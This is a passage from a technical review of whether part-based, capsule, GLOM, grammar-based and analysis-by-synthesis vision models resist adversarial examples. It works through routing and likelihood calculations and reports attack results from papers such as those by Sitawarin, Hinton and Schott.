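With PGD training, the part models gained a lot of clean accuracy but less than two points of robust accuracy. The large robustness gains, of up to 17 points, came with TRADES training, where the group had chosen settings that kept the ordinary network's clean accuracy high but left it with little robustness on two of the datasets. An intermediate setting, with a TRADES weight of 1.0, gives a fairer idea of the benefit. On Part-ImageNet, ResNet-50 and the Downsampled part model then both had a clean accuracy of 83.4%, while robust accuracy was 31.2% for ResNet-50 and 38.0% for Downsampled.

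These figures are more trustworthy than ROCK's. At 32/255, accuracy fell below 2% on every dataset, as it should when the attacker can change the image that much. RayS lowered Downsampled's accuracy on Part-ImageNet only to 71.0%, so the gradient attacks were stronger, as they normally are. Sitawarin and colleagues also designed attacks that first misled the segmenter, for example towards the part map of another class, and then attacked the whole model. None did better than AutoAttack.

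The group also found some improvement in shape recognition. On pictures repainted with other textures, accuracy rose from 40.6% for an ordinary ResNet-50 to 45.7% for Bounding-Box, with neither model adversarially trained. When they pasted objects onto backgrounds from other classes, accuracy rose from 58.6% to 65.1%.

### Does the decision have to go through parts?

Sitawarin and colleagues tested several variants of their model on Part-ImageNet, all with PGD adversarial training.

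| Variant | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 74.7% | 37.7% |
| Downsampled, trained without part labels | 76.9% | 39.6% |
| Downsampled, trained with outlines of whole objects | 83.5% | 39.2% |
| Downsampled, trained with part labels | 85.6% | 39.4% |
| Two-Headed, trained with part labels | 85.7% | 39.4% |

Part labels raised clean accuracy by 8.7 points but left robust accuracy almost unchanged. Outlines of whole objects provided most of that gain, so the benefit may come largely from learning which pixels belong to the object.

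The result in the last row doesn't fit the theory well. The Two-Headed model's segmenter and classifier share their early layers, but the classifier never receives the part maps. The model still did as well as the one that had to name the object from its parts. Labelling parts seems to be useful as an extra training task, whether or not the final decision depends on them.

The positions of the parts also did not seem to matter. When the group averaged each part map to a single number, which discards location, clean accuracy was 83.9% and robust accuracy was 39.9%, the same as with the 4-by-4 grid under the same settings. Knowing which parts are present may be enough to distinguish 11 broad classes, since an image with a wing and a beak is unlikely to show a reptile. These datasets contain few pairs like Biederman's cup and pail, which differ only in the arrangement of their parts.

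### Must an attacker fool several parts at once?

Intuitively, recognizing objects by their parts should make a model more robust, because an attacker who disguises a bird's head must also disguise its wings, torso and tail. If an attack fooled each of five separate detectors 90% of the time, and their failures were independent, it would fool all five only 59% of the time, and requiring more parts would lower that rate further.

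But the failures are not independent in either of these models, because one network detects all the parts, using nearly all the same layers for each. A perturbation that changes the shared features can therefore affect every part at once. The attacker doesn't need to plan this, since the gradient of the final loss already combines the effects on all the parts. An L-infinity budget makes the attack easier still, because changing the head's pixels by 8/255 leaves the full 8/255 available for the tail.

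The clearest test of whether parts make a model robust is to attack a part-based model that has had no adversarial training. Without it, both of Sitawarin's main models had a clean accuracy above 95% on Part-ImageNet, but AutoAttack at 8/255 reduced it to 0.0%, the same as for an ordinary ResNet-50. Attacks aimed at the segmenter reduced its pixel-labelling accuracy to below 10%. After adversarial training, that accuracy stayed above 60% under attack, which suggests that the training made the parts reliable.

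Sitawarin and colleagues found that successful attacks on the adversarially trained models made them assign most of the object's pixels to parts of the wrong class, while the outlines of the parts remained correct. A model could label a dog's head, body and feet as a reptile's, all in the right places. A check on whether the parts fit together would not catch this. ROCK's linkage rules for PartImageNet-C have a related gap. The dataset's 125 classes fall into only eight groups, and every class in a group has the same rules, so if an attack turns all the parts of one bird species into those of another, every link remains valid.

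The intuition works better when the attacker can alter only one region. In a patch attack, the attacker can change a small area of the image in any way but nothing outside it, so a patch over an animal's head leaves its tail unchanged. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), a survey, credits part-based reasoning for biological vision's robustness to this kind of attack. *Robustness Out of the Box* (2020) tested compositional networks against patches and found them more robust than adversarially trained networks. However, they were less accurate at telling similar classes apart. Fine-tuning the parts raised accuracy by nearly 15 points to 75.9%, and adding an ordinary network raised it to 93.0%, but each step reduced robustness.

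## The view that parts must be assembled into a hierarchy

Deep networks often classify a picture as a face if it has all the right parts, even when the mouth is above the eyes. De Sousa Ribeiro, Duarte and colleagues (2022) call this the Picasso problem in their survey *Learning with Capsules*. Researchers who worry about it think a model must represent not only the parts but also where each part is, which object it belongs to and how the objects form a scene.

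Much of the psychology behind this view comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who has argued since 1979 that people give each object its own frame of reference, with a top, a bottom and sides. *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (Hinton, 2021) illustrates this with a cube that stands on one corner, with the opposite corner directly above. People who imagine this cube and try to point to its other corners typically point to four, arranged in a square. There are actually six, but the cube's shape is hard to recall in an unfamiliar frame of reference.

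### Does pooling lose the arrangement?

Critics of convolutional networks blame max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block, for discarding information about position. A 2-by-2 block with the values 1, 7, 3 and 2 becomes a single 7, and the next layer receives no information about which corner the 7 came from. Pooling makes a network's output locally invariant, meaning that it stays the same when the input shifts slightly. Advocates of hierarchy want the intermediate layers to be equivariant instead, meaning that when an object moves or turns, the numbers that describe it change in a corresponding way. Information about the object's position would then still reach later layers.

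Convolution handles shifts, because moving a picture one pixel to the left moves the filter outputs one pixel to the left. It does not handle rotation, stretching or skew in this way. A network could have a separate detector for every combination of these distortions, but they have four dimensions (rotation, skew and stretching in two directions), so ten settings for each would require 10,000 versions of every detector.

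Pooling need not discard the arrangement of parts, though. Durgule's small clothing classifier pools twice and still ends with a 7-by-7 grid, and its last layer has a separate weight for each position. A mouth above the eyes would therefore give that layer different inputs from a mouth below them. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* (Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck, 2023) also finds that these networks can learn spatial relations. Perhaps they often fail to because ordinary training does little to encourage it, with few examples such as scrambled faces labelled "not a face".

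### Capsules and their votes

The best-known attempt to build the arrangement into a network is the capsule. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) defines a capsule as a group of neurons whose outputs form a vector. The vector's length represents the probability that a certain part or object is present, and its direction represents the pose (position, size and orientation) and other properties such as stroke thickness.

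Each capsule for a part predicts the pose of every whole it might belong to. If $\mathbf{u}_i$ is the vector of part $i$, its prediction, or vote, for whole $j$ is

$$\hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i} = \mathbf{W}_{ij}\,\mathbf{u}_i$$

The network learns the matrix $\mathbf{W}_{ij}$ in training and uses it for every image. The matrix can encode, for example, where the centre of a face lies relative to its mouth. When the viewpoint changes, the poses of all the parts change together, so votes that agreed before should still agree. In a scrambled face, the votes from the mouth and the eyes would place the face in different positions.

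The network then decides how much of each part's vote to send to each whole, a process known as routing. Every pair of part and whole has a routing score $b_{ij}$, which starts at zero. Each round has four steps:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{e^{b_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{b_{ik}}}, \qquad \mathbf{s}_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\,\hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i}$$

$$\mathbf{v}_j = \frac{\|\mathbf{s}_j\|}{1+\|\mathbf{s}_j\|^2}\;\mathbf{s}_j, \qquad b_{ij} \leftarrow b_{ij} + \hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i}\cdot\mathbf{v}_j$$

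The first step turns each part's scores into shares $c_{ij}$ that add up to 1 across the wholes. The second sums the votes for each whole, weighted by those shares. The third applies the squashing function, which keeps the direction of the sum but brings its length below 1. A sum of length 0.1 shrinks to about 0.01, one of length 1 to 0.5, and one of length 10 to 0.99. The last step raises a part's score for a whole if the part's vote points the same way as the whole's output $\mathbf{v}_j$, and lowers it if the two point in opposite directions.

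### Two rounds of routing by hand

Suppose an image contains an eye, a nose and an upside-down mouth, and the only possible wholes are a face and a cup. Each part votes for each whole, and each vote is a pair of numbers. For the face, (0, 2) means upright and (0, −2) means upside down. The eye and the nose vote for an upright face, and the mouth votes for an upside-down one. The votes for the cup are weaker and disagree with one another.

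| Part | Vote for face | Vote for cup | Share to face, round 1 | Agreement with face | Agreement with cup | Share to face, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | (0, 2) | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Nose | (0, 2) | (−1, 0) | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Mouth | (0, −2) | (0, 1) | 0.50 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.23 |

In round 1, every share is a half. The weighted votes for the face add up to (0, 1), which the squashing function shortens to (0, 0.5). The weighted votes for the cup add up to (0, 0.5), which it shortens to (0, 0.2). The eye's agreement with the face is 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the mouth's is −1.

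The agreements become the new scores. The eye's share to the face is $e^1/(e^1+e^0) = 0.73$, and the mouth's is $e^{-1}/(e^{-1}+e^{0.2}) = 0.23$. In round 2 the votes for the face add up to

$$0.73 \times 2 + 0.73 \times 2 - 0.23 \times 2 = 2.46$$

in the upright direction, and squashing gives a length of 0.86. The cup's length rises too, to 0.37, because it now receives most of the mouth's vote.

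The face has gone from 0.50 to 0.86 although the mouth is still upside down. Routing mostly ignores the part that doesn't fit instead of counting it as evidence against the face. This is sensible in a cluttered scene, where the odd part may belong to something else, but it makes capsules a weaker answer to the Picasso problem than they first appear. An attacker must get several votes to agree on the wrong whole, but once that whole is ahead, routing helps the attack by giving that whole a larger share of the votes.

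### How well capsules recognise objects

Sabour and colleagues' network for handwritten digits begins with two ordinary convolutional steps, which produce 1,152 small capsules of eight numbers each. Three rounds of routing combine the votes of these capsules into ten digit capsules of 16 numbers each. During training, a separate decoder learns to redraw the image from the correct digit's capsule alone, which encourages the capsule to record how the digit looks. One of the 16 numbers almost always controlled the digit's width.

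The capsule network misclassified 0.25% of MNIST digits, compared with 0.39% for a convolutional network with over four times as many parameters. On pairs of digits printed almost on top of each other, the capsule network's error rate was 5.2% and the convolutional network's was 8.1%. The group then trained both kinds of network on shifted digits and tested them on digits that were also slightly rotated, stretched or skewed. The capsule network classified 79% correctly and the convolutional network 66%, although they were equally accurate on digits that were only shifted.

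Capsule networks did worse on photographs. An ensemble of seven had an error rate of 10.6% on CIFAR-10, about the same as the first convolutional networks tested on it. Sabour and colleagues suspected that this was because a capsule network tends to account for everything in the image, and the backgrounds in CIFAR-10 vary too much for a network of reasonable size.

In *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing*, Hinton, Sabour and Frosst (2018) redesigned the capsule to have a 4-by-4 pose matrix $M_i$ and a separate number for the probability that the part is present. A vote is the product $V_{ij} = M_i W_{ij}$. Each $W_{ij}$ has 16 entries, whereas a matrix that maps one 16-number vector to another has 256.

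The new routing looks for tight clusters of votes. It treats each whole as a Gaussian cloud and alternates between two steps, as in the expectation-maximisation algorithm from statistics. One step computes the mean and the spread $\sigma_j^h$ of the votes assigned to whole $j$, for each of the 16 entries $h$, and sets the probability that the whole is present:

$$a_j = \text{logistic}\Big(\lambda\Big(\beta_a - \sum_h (\beta_u + \log \sigma_j^h)\sum_i R_{ij}\Big)\Big)$$

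Here $R_{ij}$ is the amount of part $i$ assigned to the whole, the network learns $\beta_a$ and $\beta_u$, and $\lambda$ grows with each round. The other step reassigns each part, favouring wholes that are probably present and whose clouds contain its vote. Tight agreement matters a lot because halving the spread in all 16 entries reduces the cost by 16 × 0.69, or about 11, for each part assigned. The older routing used the angle between vectors, which hardly distinguishes good agreement from excellent.

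Hinton and colleagues tested the design on smallNORB, a set of greyscale photographs of toys in five classes, taken from many angles. The capsule network's error rate was 1.8%, compared with 5.2% for a convolutional network with over 13 times as many parameters. They then trained both models on a limited range of camera directions and stopped training the capsule network when its error on those directions matched the convolutional network's 3.7%. On new directions, the capsule network misclassified 13.5% of images and the convolutional network 20%. These results support the claim that capsules handle new viewpoints better, but adversarial examples don't change the viewpoint.

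The 2018 paper also criticised the original routing because its rounds did not minimise any sensible objective. *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules* (2025) later supplied an objective and a proof that the process converges. Convergence means that the votes settle, but they can settle on the wrong class. More rounds do not always help. On smallNORB, the matrix version's error rose from 1.8% with three rounds to 3.9% with five.

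### The early robustness claims

Hinton and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method to attack their capsule network trained on smallNORB. Small perturbations lowered its accuracy much less than a convolutional network's. The capsule network's accuracy never fell below 20%, which is chance for five classes, while the convolutional network's was well below that at $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The capsule network was also more robust to an iterative version of the attack.

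The 20% floor is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because Athalye and colleagues list accuracy that stays above zero however large the attack's budget as a sign of a faulty evaluation. Hinton's group checked for one possible fault and found that the capsule network's gradients contained fewer zeros than the convolutional network's and were about 100 times smaller. Size alone should not matter, since the attack uses only the sign of each gradient component. But a gradient that has passed through several rounds of routing can be non-zero and still point in a direction that doesn't help the attack.

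The group's last test supports the same conclusion. They made adversarial examples on one convolutional network and tested them on the capsule network and a second convolutional network. The capsule network was not noticeably better at resisting them. If capsules used more robust features, they should have resisted examples made on another network too. In *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021) later bypassed the routing by attacking the votes directly.

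### Detecting an attack by redrawing the image

Another use of capsules accepts that attacks will succeed and tries to notice them. Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018), in *DARCCC*, let the decoder redraw the image from the winning capsule. If an attack has made a 4 register as a 9, the decoder draws a 9, which does not match the 4 in the input. The system raises an alarm when

$$\|r(\mathbf{v}_p) - x\|_2 > \theta$$

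where $x$ is the input, $\mathbf{v}_p$ the capsule of the predicted class and $r$ the decoder. Later work set the threshold $\theta$ so that 95% of clean validation images fall below it. The system therefore rejects about one clean image in twenty.

Frosst and colleagues found the method very effective on three datasets against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. A stronger attack, which also kept the reconstruction error low, could fool the detector, but typically only by making the image resemble the other class. This is the most encouraging result for capsules, because an image altered until it looks like a 9 is no longer an adversarial example in the usual sense.

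The method's success may not be due entirely to capsules, since it also worked quite well for convolutional networks that had learned to redraw the image from their last hidden layer. A follow-up, *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019), compared the two kinds of network and found that capsules detected attacks best. The method also depends on good reconstructions. If the decoder redraws clean photographs badly, as it might with CIFAR-10's varied backgrounds, the threshold has to be high, and attacks can fall below it and go undetected. Comparing an image with a reconstruction is also the central idea of analysis by synthesis, which recognises an image by finding the causes that would best reproduce it.

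### Why Hinton moved on to GLOM

By 2021 Hinton considered capsules a disappointment. They had some success on small datasets but did not scale well, and he wrote that, unlike practical ideas, they did not "just want to work". Part of the problem is that graphics processors and their software suit standard layers. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues describe a capsule model that for this reason ran much more slowly than the convolutional network it was compared with, even though it did about a quarter as much arithmetic.

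Hinton saw a more basic flaw in giving each type of part its own capsule. A car's headlight and a person's eye look alike and sit in similar places on the car and the face. A capsule shared by both cannot indicate to the next level which whole the part belongs to, but with separate capsules the network cannot reuse what it has learned about one part for the other.

His alternative, GLOM, divides the image into a grid of small patches and gives each patch a column of about five vectors. On a patch at the edge of a nostril, the vectors might represent a nostril, a nose, a face and a person, from the bottom up. All columns use the same weights. At each time step, every vector becomes a weighted average of four things:

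- a prediction from the vector one level below, such as what face would have this nose;
- a prediction from the vector one level above, which also uses the patch's location, so that the same face vector predicts a nose in one place and a mouth in another;
- its own previous value;
- the vectors at the same level in nearby columns, with more weight on similar ones.

For the last of these, the weight that location $x$ gives to location $y$ is proportional to

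$$\exp(\beta\, L_x \cdot L_y)$$

where $L_x$ is the vector at $x$ for the level in question and $\beta$ controls how selective the attention is. The weights that a location gives out add up to 1. Suppose a location has two neighbours, and its vector's scalar product with theirs is 0.9 and 0.1. With $\beta = 1$ the more similar neighbour gets 69% of the weight, and with $\beta = 5$ it gets 98%.

Similar vectors therefore pull each other closer until whole regions, which Hinton calls islands of agreement, share the same vector. All the patches of a face would share one vector at the face level and split into smaller islands, for the nose and the mouth, at the level below. The islands form the part-whole hierarchy, which can differ between images without any change to the network's wiring. A part's prediction can also start vague and sharpen as the context becomes clearer, whereas a capsule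 network keeps the votes fixed and changes only their weights.

Hinton stated plainly that GLOM was not a working system. Others have since built some versions:

- Culp, Sabour and Hinton (2022), in *Testing GLOM's ability to infer wholes from ambiguous parts*, trained a much simplified one. It formed the expected islands and tolerated strong random noise in its input.
- Garau (2022), in *Interpretable Part Whole Hierarchies and Conceptual Semantic Relationships in Neural Networks*, describes a larger system for image classification. Its internal features group animals together and vehicles together, with birds and aeroplanes at the edges of their groups.
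- *Modern GLOM* (2026) still lists basic obstacles to storing the hierarchy inside a network. Each part must learn which whole it belongs to, the pattern of connections differs from layer to layer, and the vectors for different wholes tend to become identical. It proposes encoding the hierarchy outside the network.

Tolerance of random noise is weak evidence of resistance to attack. An attacker might have to shift many columns at once to overturn an island, but the columns share their weights, so a pattern that misleads one may mislead others. Experiments are needed to determine whether GLOM's averaging would correct such an error or spread it.

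### Binding features to the objects they belong to

A brain may have neurons for a vertical bar and neurons for the letter T, but it also needs to represent that this bar is part of that T. Neuroscientists call this feature binding.

Simon Stringer and others think that the brain binds parts to wholes using the timing of nerve impulses. In the simplest circuit, one neuron detects the bar of a T and helps to trigger a second, which detects the T. Both send signals to a third, the binding neuron. Suppose a signal takes 5 milliseconds from the bar neuron to the T neuron, 7 from the T neuron to the binding neuron, and 12 from the bar neuron directly to the binding neuron. If the bar neuron triggers the T neuron, both signals reach the binding neuron 12 milliseconds after the bar neuron fires, and together they make it fire. If something else triggers the T neuron, the signals usually arrive at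 different times and the binding neuron stays silent.

In *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model*, Gardner, McCarthy and colleagues (2026) simulated a network of this kind, modelled on the primate visual system, and showed it simple shapes with convex and concave sides. After learning without labels, the network contained many such circuits, even though the input impulses had random timing. It did not develop neurons for whole shapes or for combinations of sides. The group suggests that the mechanism could make computer vision more robust to adversarial inputs, but has not tested this by attacking the network.

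Leadholm and Stringer (2022) did test the idea, in *Hierarchical binding in convolutional neural networks*. Leadholm had presented the research in a 2020 talk, announced as *Niels Leadholm on Hierarchical Feature Binding and Robust Machine Vision*. Their networks approximate binding with unpooling layers instead of impulses and delays. These layers restore the location of the maximum value, which pooling discards. When pooling has reduced a block with the values 1, 7, 3 and 2 to a single 7, an unpooling layer puts the 7 back in its original corner and fills the other places with zeros. The classifier can then use abstract features together with a record of where the supporting low-level features were.

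Leadholm and Stringer attacked the networks under L0, L2 and L-infinity limits, with and without access to the model's internals. The binding networks were more robust than ordinary ones across a broad range of attacks, most clearly when the attacker had no access. They checked that misleading gradients did not explain their main results, and reported that a sufficiently powerful attacker could still break the model.

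When the researchers varied the design, robustness seemed to depend on keeping low-level information in general alongside the abstract features, rather than on recording which particular low-level features had produced each abstract feature. This finding counts against their starting point. The experiment is better evidence for giving the classifier more detail than for telling it which low-level features belong to which abstract ones.

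### Grammars for images

Other researchers write the hierarchy as a set of rules, much as a grammar describes sentences. In *A Stochastic Grammar of Images*, Zhu and Mumford (2006) organised the rules as a graph with two kinds of branching. An "and" node splits an object into parts that must all be present, such as a face into eyes, nose and mouth. An "or" node offers alternatives, such as an open or a closed mouth. Three kinds of eyes, four noses and five mouths give 60 faces from 12 components. The grammar also assigns probabilities to the alternatives and to the spatial relations between parts.

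To recognise an image $I$, the system looks for the most probable parse $g$, a complete choice of objects, parts and positions:

$$g^* = \arg\max_g \; \big[\log p(I \mid g) + \log p(g)\big]$$

The first term measures how well the parse accounts for the pixels, and the second measures how plausible the arrangement is. As in the older constellation models, the second term penalizes an object for a misplaced part, which capsule routing mostly fails to do. The number of possible parses is enormous, so a practical system needs shortcuts to search them. Shewmake, Buracas and colleagues also use Bayesian inference to divide scenes into parts and wholes, but their hierarchical network learns the decomposition without supervision.

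The recursive cortical network of George and colleagues (2017) is a well-known system of this type and fits the kind of CAPTCHA solver that Yuille and Liu had in mind. It models an object's outline separately from the colour and texture of its surface, so it can recognise a letter filled with an unfamiliar colour or texture. It represents the outline as a hierarchy of features and pools. A feature requires all its pieces, and a pool allows one piece to take any of several slightly shifted positions. Links between neighbouring pools stop a line from breaking apart when its pieces shift.

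The system identifies candidate letters in a quick upward pass through the hierarchy. In a downward pass, it then checks each candidate against the edges in the image and, where two letters overlap, determines which edges belong to which letter. It solved 66.6% of the reCAPTCHA images in the group's test. For comparison, the accuracy of a convolutional network trained on millions of CAPTCHAs fell to 38.4% when the letters were spaced 15% further apart, and to 7% when they were spaced 25% further apart.

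These results show that a model with explicit structure can handle layouts on which a network trained on one style fails. But CAPTCHA designers don't tailor their distortions to a particular solver, whereas an attacker with access to the model would search for the few edge pixels whose removal makes the downward pass reject the correct letter.

### Compositional networks and what occlusion tests measure

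Kortylewski, He, Yuille and colleagues (2020) combined the two traditions in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*. An ordinary convolutional network turns the image into a grid of feature vectors. A generative model for each class replaces the usual final layers and describes which features to expect at each position, with separate versions for different viewpoints. An occluder model describes features that do not belong to the object, and the network uses whichever model fits better at each position.

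Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car covers 100 positions in an image and a tree hides 40 of them. The "car" model gives each visible position a log-probability of −1 and each hidden one −10, because bark looks very unlike a car. The "bus" model gives −3 for each visible position and −4 for each hidden one. Without an occluder model, the total is −460 for "car" and −340 for "bus", so "bus" wins. If any position can instead be explained by an occluder model with a log-probability of −3.5, the totals rise to −200 for "car" and −320 for "bus", so "car" wins.

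The occluder model limits how much any one position can count against the correct class. This helps when something covers part of the object, and it may explain why compositional networks did well against patch attacks.

A small perturbation of the whole image avoids the limit. Suppose an attacker shifts the features at all 100 positions of an unobstructed car, so that the score for "car" falls from −1 to −3.2 at each position and the score for "bus" rises from −3 to −2.5. The totals are then −250 for "bus" and −320 for "car", so the network classifies the car as a bus. No position scores low enough for the occluder model to replace the object model, so the network ignores none of the shifted features. An attacker can produce these shifts because the features come from an ordinary convolutional network.

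## The view that perception should infer what produced the image

Compositional networks account only for features that an ordinary network has computed. Advocates of analysis by synthesis want a model to account for the image itself, using a description of how scenes produce images. When that description is a computer-graphics program, researchers also call the approach inverse graphics.

### Vision as inference

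Yuille and Kersten (2026), in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, apply Bayes' rule to whole scenes, with a state of the world $W$ in place of a class. The best interpretation of an image $I$ is the $W$ with the highest $P(W \mid I)$, which is the $W$ that maximizes the likelihood, $P(I \mid W)$, times the prior, $P(W)$. Vision needs both because many scenes can produce the same image. A round outline could come from a ball or from a flat disc facing the viewer. The ball is the better guess because it looks round from every side, while the disc looks round only face-on.

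Illusions suggest that people do something similar. A dark patch in the right place on the ground can make an object seem to float, apparently because the viewer takes the patch for a shadow. Yuille and Kersten find such effects hard to explain unless people are estimating a three-dimensional scene. They add that people do this only approximately, and only when they need to, since catching a ball or driving a car requires much less information than a full description of the scene would contain.

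They blame adversarial examples on datasets too small to represent the complexity of natural images. They also concede that the best decision depends only on $P(W \mid I)$, which a network can learn directly, and that with enough data networks may work on almost all real-world images. They argue for learning the likelihood and the prior separately because this is sometimes easier when data are limited. For example, an edge detector built this way learned from pictures of house interiors and also worked well on pictures of the countryside.

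Adversarial images are almost absent from any collection of photographs, however large, so a network that fits $P(W \mid I)$ perfectly on photographs can still give any output for them. A likelihood $P(I \mid W)$ at least provides a rule for scoring images that nobody has photographed.

### Why a faint pattern should not matter

An ordinary classifier can name an animal from a faint texture and ignore the rest of the picture. A generative model has to account for every pixel, so a pattern that neither a cat nor a dog would produce lowers the image's likelihood under both labels.

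Some algebra makes this more precise. Let $a$ be the model's best attempt to draw the image $x$ as a cat, and $b$ its best attempt to draw it as a dog. Suppose the model treats whatever is left over as random noise with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every pixel. The lead of "cat" over "dog" in log-likelihood is then

$$\frac{\|x-b\|^2 - \|x-a\|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

If an attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ and the two drawings stay the same, the lead changes by $\delta \cdot (a-b)/\sigma^2$. Any part of the perturbation at right angles to $a-b$ has no effect. For a given L2 length, the best attack moves the image along $b-a$, which subtracts some of the cat drawing and adds some of the dog drawing, and a person should be able to see that change.

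This result depends heavily on the assumption about noise. Assuming equal noise in every pixel rules out the large weights that made Ilyas's two-cloud classifier fragile, even though that classifier was also generative. A classifier with a crude model of the noise may therefore be more robust than one with an accurate model.

### A separate model for each digit

The best-known test of the idea is the Analysis by Synthesis model (ABS) for handwritten digits. *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model, which consists of ten variational autoencoders, each trained on images of a different digit. In each autoencoder, a decoder network turns eight numbers $z$, the hidden causes, into an image, and an encoder network estimates which values of $z$ could have produced a given image.

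The exact probability of an image under the "7" model would require a sum over every possible $z$. Training instead raises a lower bound on its logarithm:

$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - D_{KL}\big[q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big]$$

Here $q(z \mid x)$ is the encoder's estimate and $p(z)$ is a standard bell curve centred on zero. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second measures how far apart these two distributions are and penalises the difference.

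The usual way to classify a new image would be to run each encoder and compare the ten bounds. But an encoder is an ordinary neural network. An attacker could perturb a 7 so that the encoder for 7s returns bad hidden causes, the decoder draws a poor 7, and another digit wins. Schott and colleagues therefore used the encoders only in training. At test time ABS searches for the hidden causes directly. With the width of $q$ fixed, the score for digit $y$ is, up to a constant,

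$$\ell_y^*(x) = \max_z \left[ -\frac{\|G_y(z) - x\|^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{\|z\|^2}{2} \right]$$

where $G_y$ is the decoder for that digit. Classification takes three steps:

1. For each digit, try 8,000 random values of $z$ and keep the best.
2. Improve it with 50 steps of gradient descent.
3. Turn the ten scores into probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\alpha \ell_y^*(x)} + \eta}{\sum_c \big(e^{\alpha \ell_c^*(x)} + \eta\big)}$$

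The constant $\alpha$ sets the scale, and $\eta$ is there for images that resemble no digit. Suppose $\eta$ is 1 and an image of static gets a value of 0.002 for one digit and 0.00001 for each of the others. Every digit then receives a probability of about 10%, whereas the first would receive 96% without $\eta$.

Schott and colleagues checked this by starting from noise and changing the pixels to raise the model's probability for a chosen digit to 90%, much as Salvatore's group later did with cats. An ordinary network and Mądry's adversarially trained one both gave confident labels to unrecognisable images. ABS did not give confident labels to images that far from real digits.

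### A guarantee from distances

Because ABS compares distances, simple geometry limits what an attacker can do. Suppose the closest 7 that the model can draw lies at distance $d_y$ from an image of a 7, and the closest drawing of any other digit lies at distance $d_c$. Ignore the penalty on $z$ for the moment. A perturbation of L2 length $\varepsilon$ can increase the first distance to at most $d_y + \varepsilon$ and reduce the second to at least $d_c - \varepsilon$. The answer cannot change while

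$$d_y + \varepsilon < d_c - \varepsilon, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \varepsilon < \frac{d_c - d_y}{2}$$

If the image is at distance 1 from the best drawing of a 7 and at distance 5 from the best drawing of anything else, no change smaller than 2 can flip the answer.

The penalty on $z$ makes the guarantee slightly smaller. In the worst case the rival digit needs no unusual hidden causes and pays no penalty, while the correct digit pays $\|z\|^2/2$. Working through the same comparison gives

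$$\varepsilon < \frac{d_c - d_y}{2} - \frac{\sigma^2 \|z\|^2}{2\,(d_c + d_y)}$$

With $\sigma^2\|z\|^2 = 2.4$, the guarantee in the example falls from 2 to 1.8.

The guaranteed distance averaged 0.69 across the MNIST test images. Schott and colleagues compare this with the average of 0.48 that Hein and Andriushchenko achieved for a network of similar accuracy. The 0.69 figure relies on the assumption that the search found the closest drawing of every wrong digit, since missing one would lead to an overestimate of $d_c$. This assumption is fairly safe because there were only eight hidden causes and thousands of starting points, and repeating the search with other random seeds hardly changed the average.

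The argument doesn't require the hidden causes to be real causes. It applies equally to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new image the label of the closest training image. The advantage of ABS is that it can generate a 7 closer to the input than any stored 7. On photographs, it would lose most of that advantage if its generated images were poor. For example, if its closest generated cat were at distance 20 from a picture of a cat and its closest generated dog at distance 20.2, the guarantee would cover only changes to the picture smaller than 0.1.

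### What the attacks found

The guarantee is a lower bound on robustness. For an upper bound, Schott's group ran many kinds of attack and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. Some attacks used gradients estimated from the model's outputs, and others used only its final answers. One attack, designed for ABS, finds the model's best reconstruction of the image as the most likely wrong digit, moves the image 1% of the way towards it, and repeats until the model's answer changes.

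The table shows accuracy on clean digits and under attacks limited to an L2 distance of 1.5, an L-infinity distance of 0.3, or 12 changed pixels. The binarised models round every pixel to black or white before classifying the image.

| Model | Clean | L2 | L-infinity | 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Ordinary network, binarised | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
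| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 53% | 22% | 34% |
| Mądry's adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| ABS, binarised | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

ABS is by far the most robust under L2 attack, and most of the perturbed digits that fooled it look partway between two digits, as the algebra predicts. Mądry's network, which was trained against L-infinity attacks, did worse than an ordinary network when the attacker could change 12 pixels freely.

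The 8% under L-infinity attack need not contradict the L2 result, because the L-infinity budget allows much larger changes. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an L2 length of 8.4. Suppose the best drawings of the right and wrong digit differ by 0.5 in each of 100 pixels, and the image lies at an L2 distance of 1 from the first drawing and 5 from the second. If the drawings stay fixed, the attacker has to change each of those 100 pixels by 0.24 to make the image equally close to both. That change has an L2 length of 2.4, which exceeds the L2 budget but is well within the L-infinity budget.

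Binarisation raised the accuracy of ABS from 8% to 77%, but the gain has little to do with inferring causes. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so rounding them removes most changes smaller than 0.5. The ordinary network gained about as much from rounding, going from 0% to 64%. Under L2 attack, rounding halved the accuracy of ABS, presumably because a tiny change to a grey pixel can now turn it fully black or white.

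The L2 figure for Mądry's network depended heavily on a single method, the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image the model misclassifies and works back towards the original using only the model's predictions. Attacks that used the exact gradient had made the network look much stronger. ABS could have a similar hidden weakness, because its search prevents an attacker from computing gradients in the normal way. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this may have given it an unfair advantage, and they released the model for others to attack.

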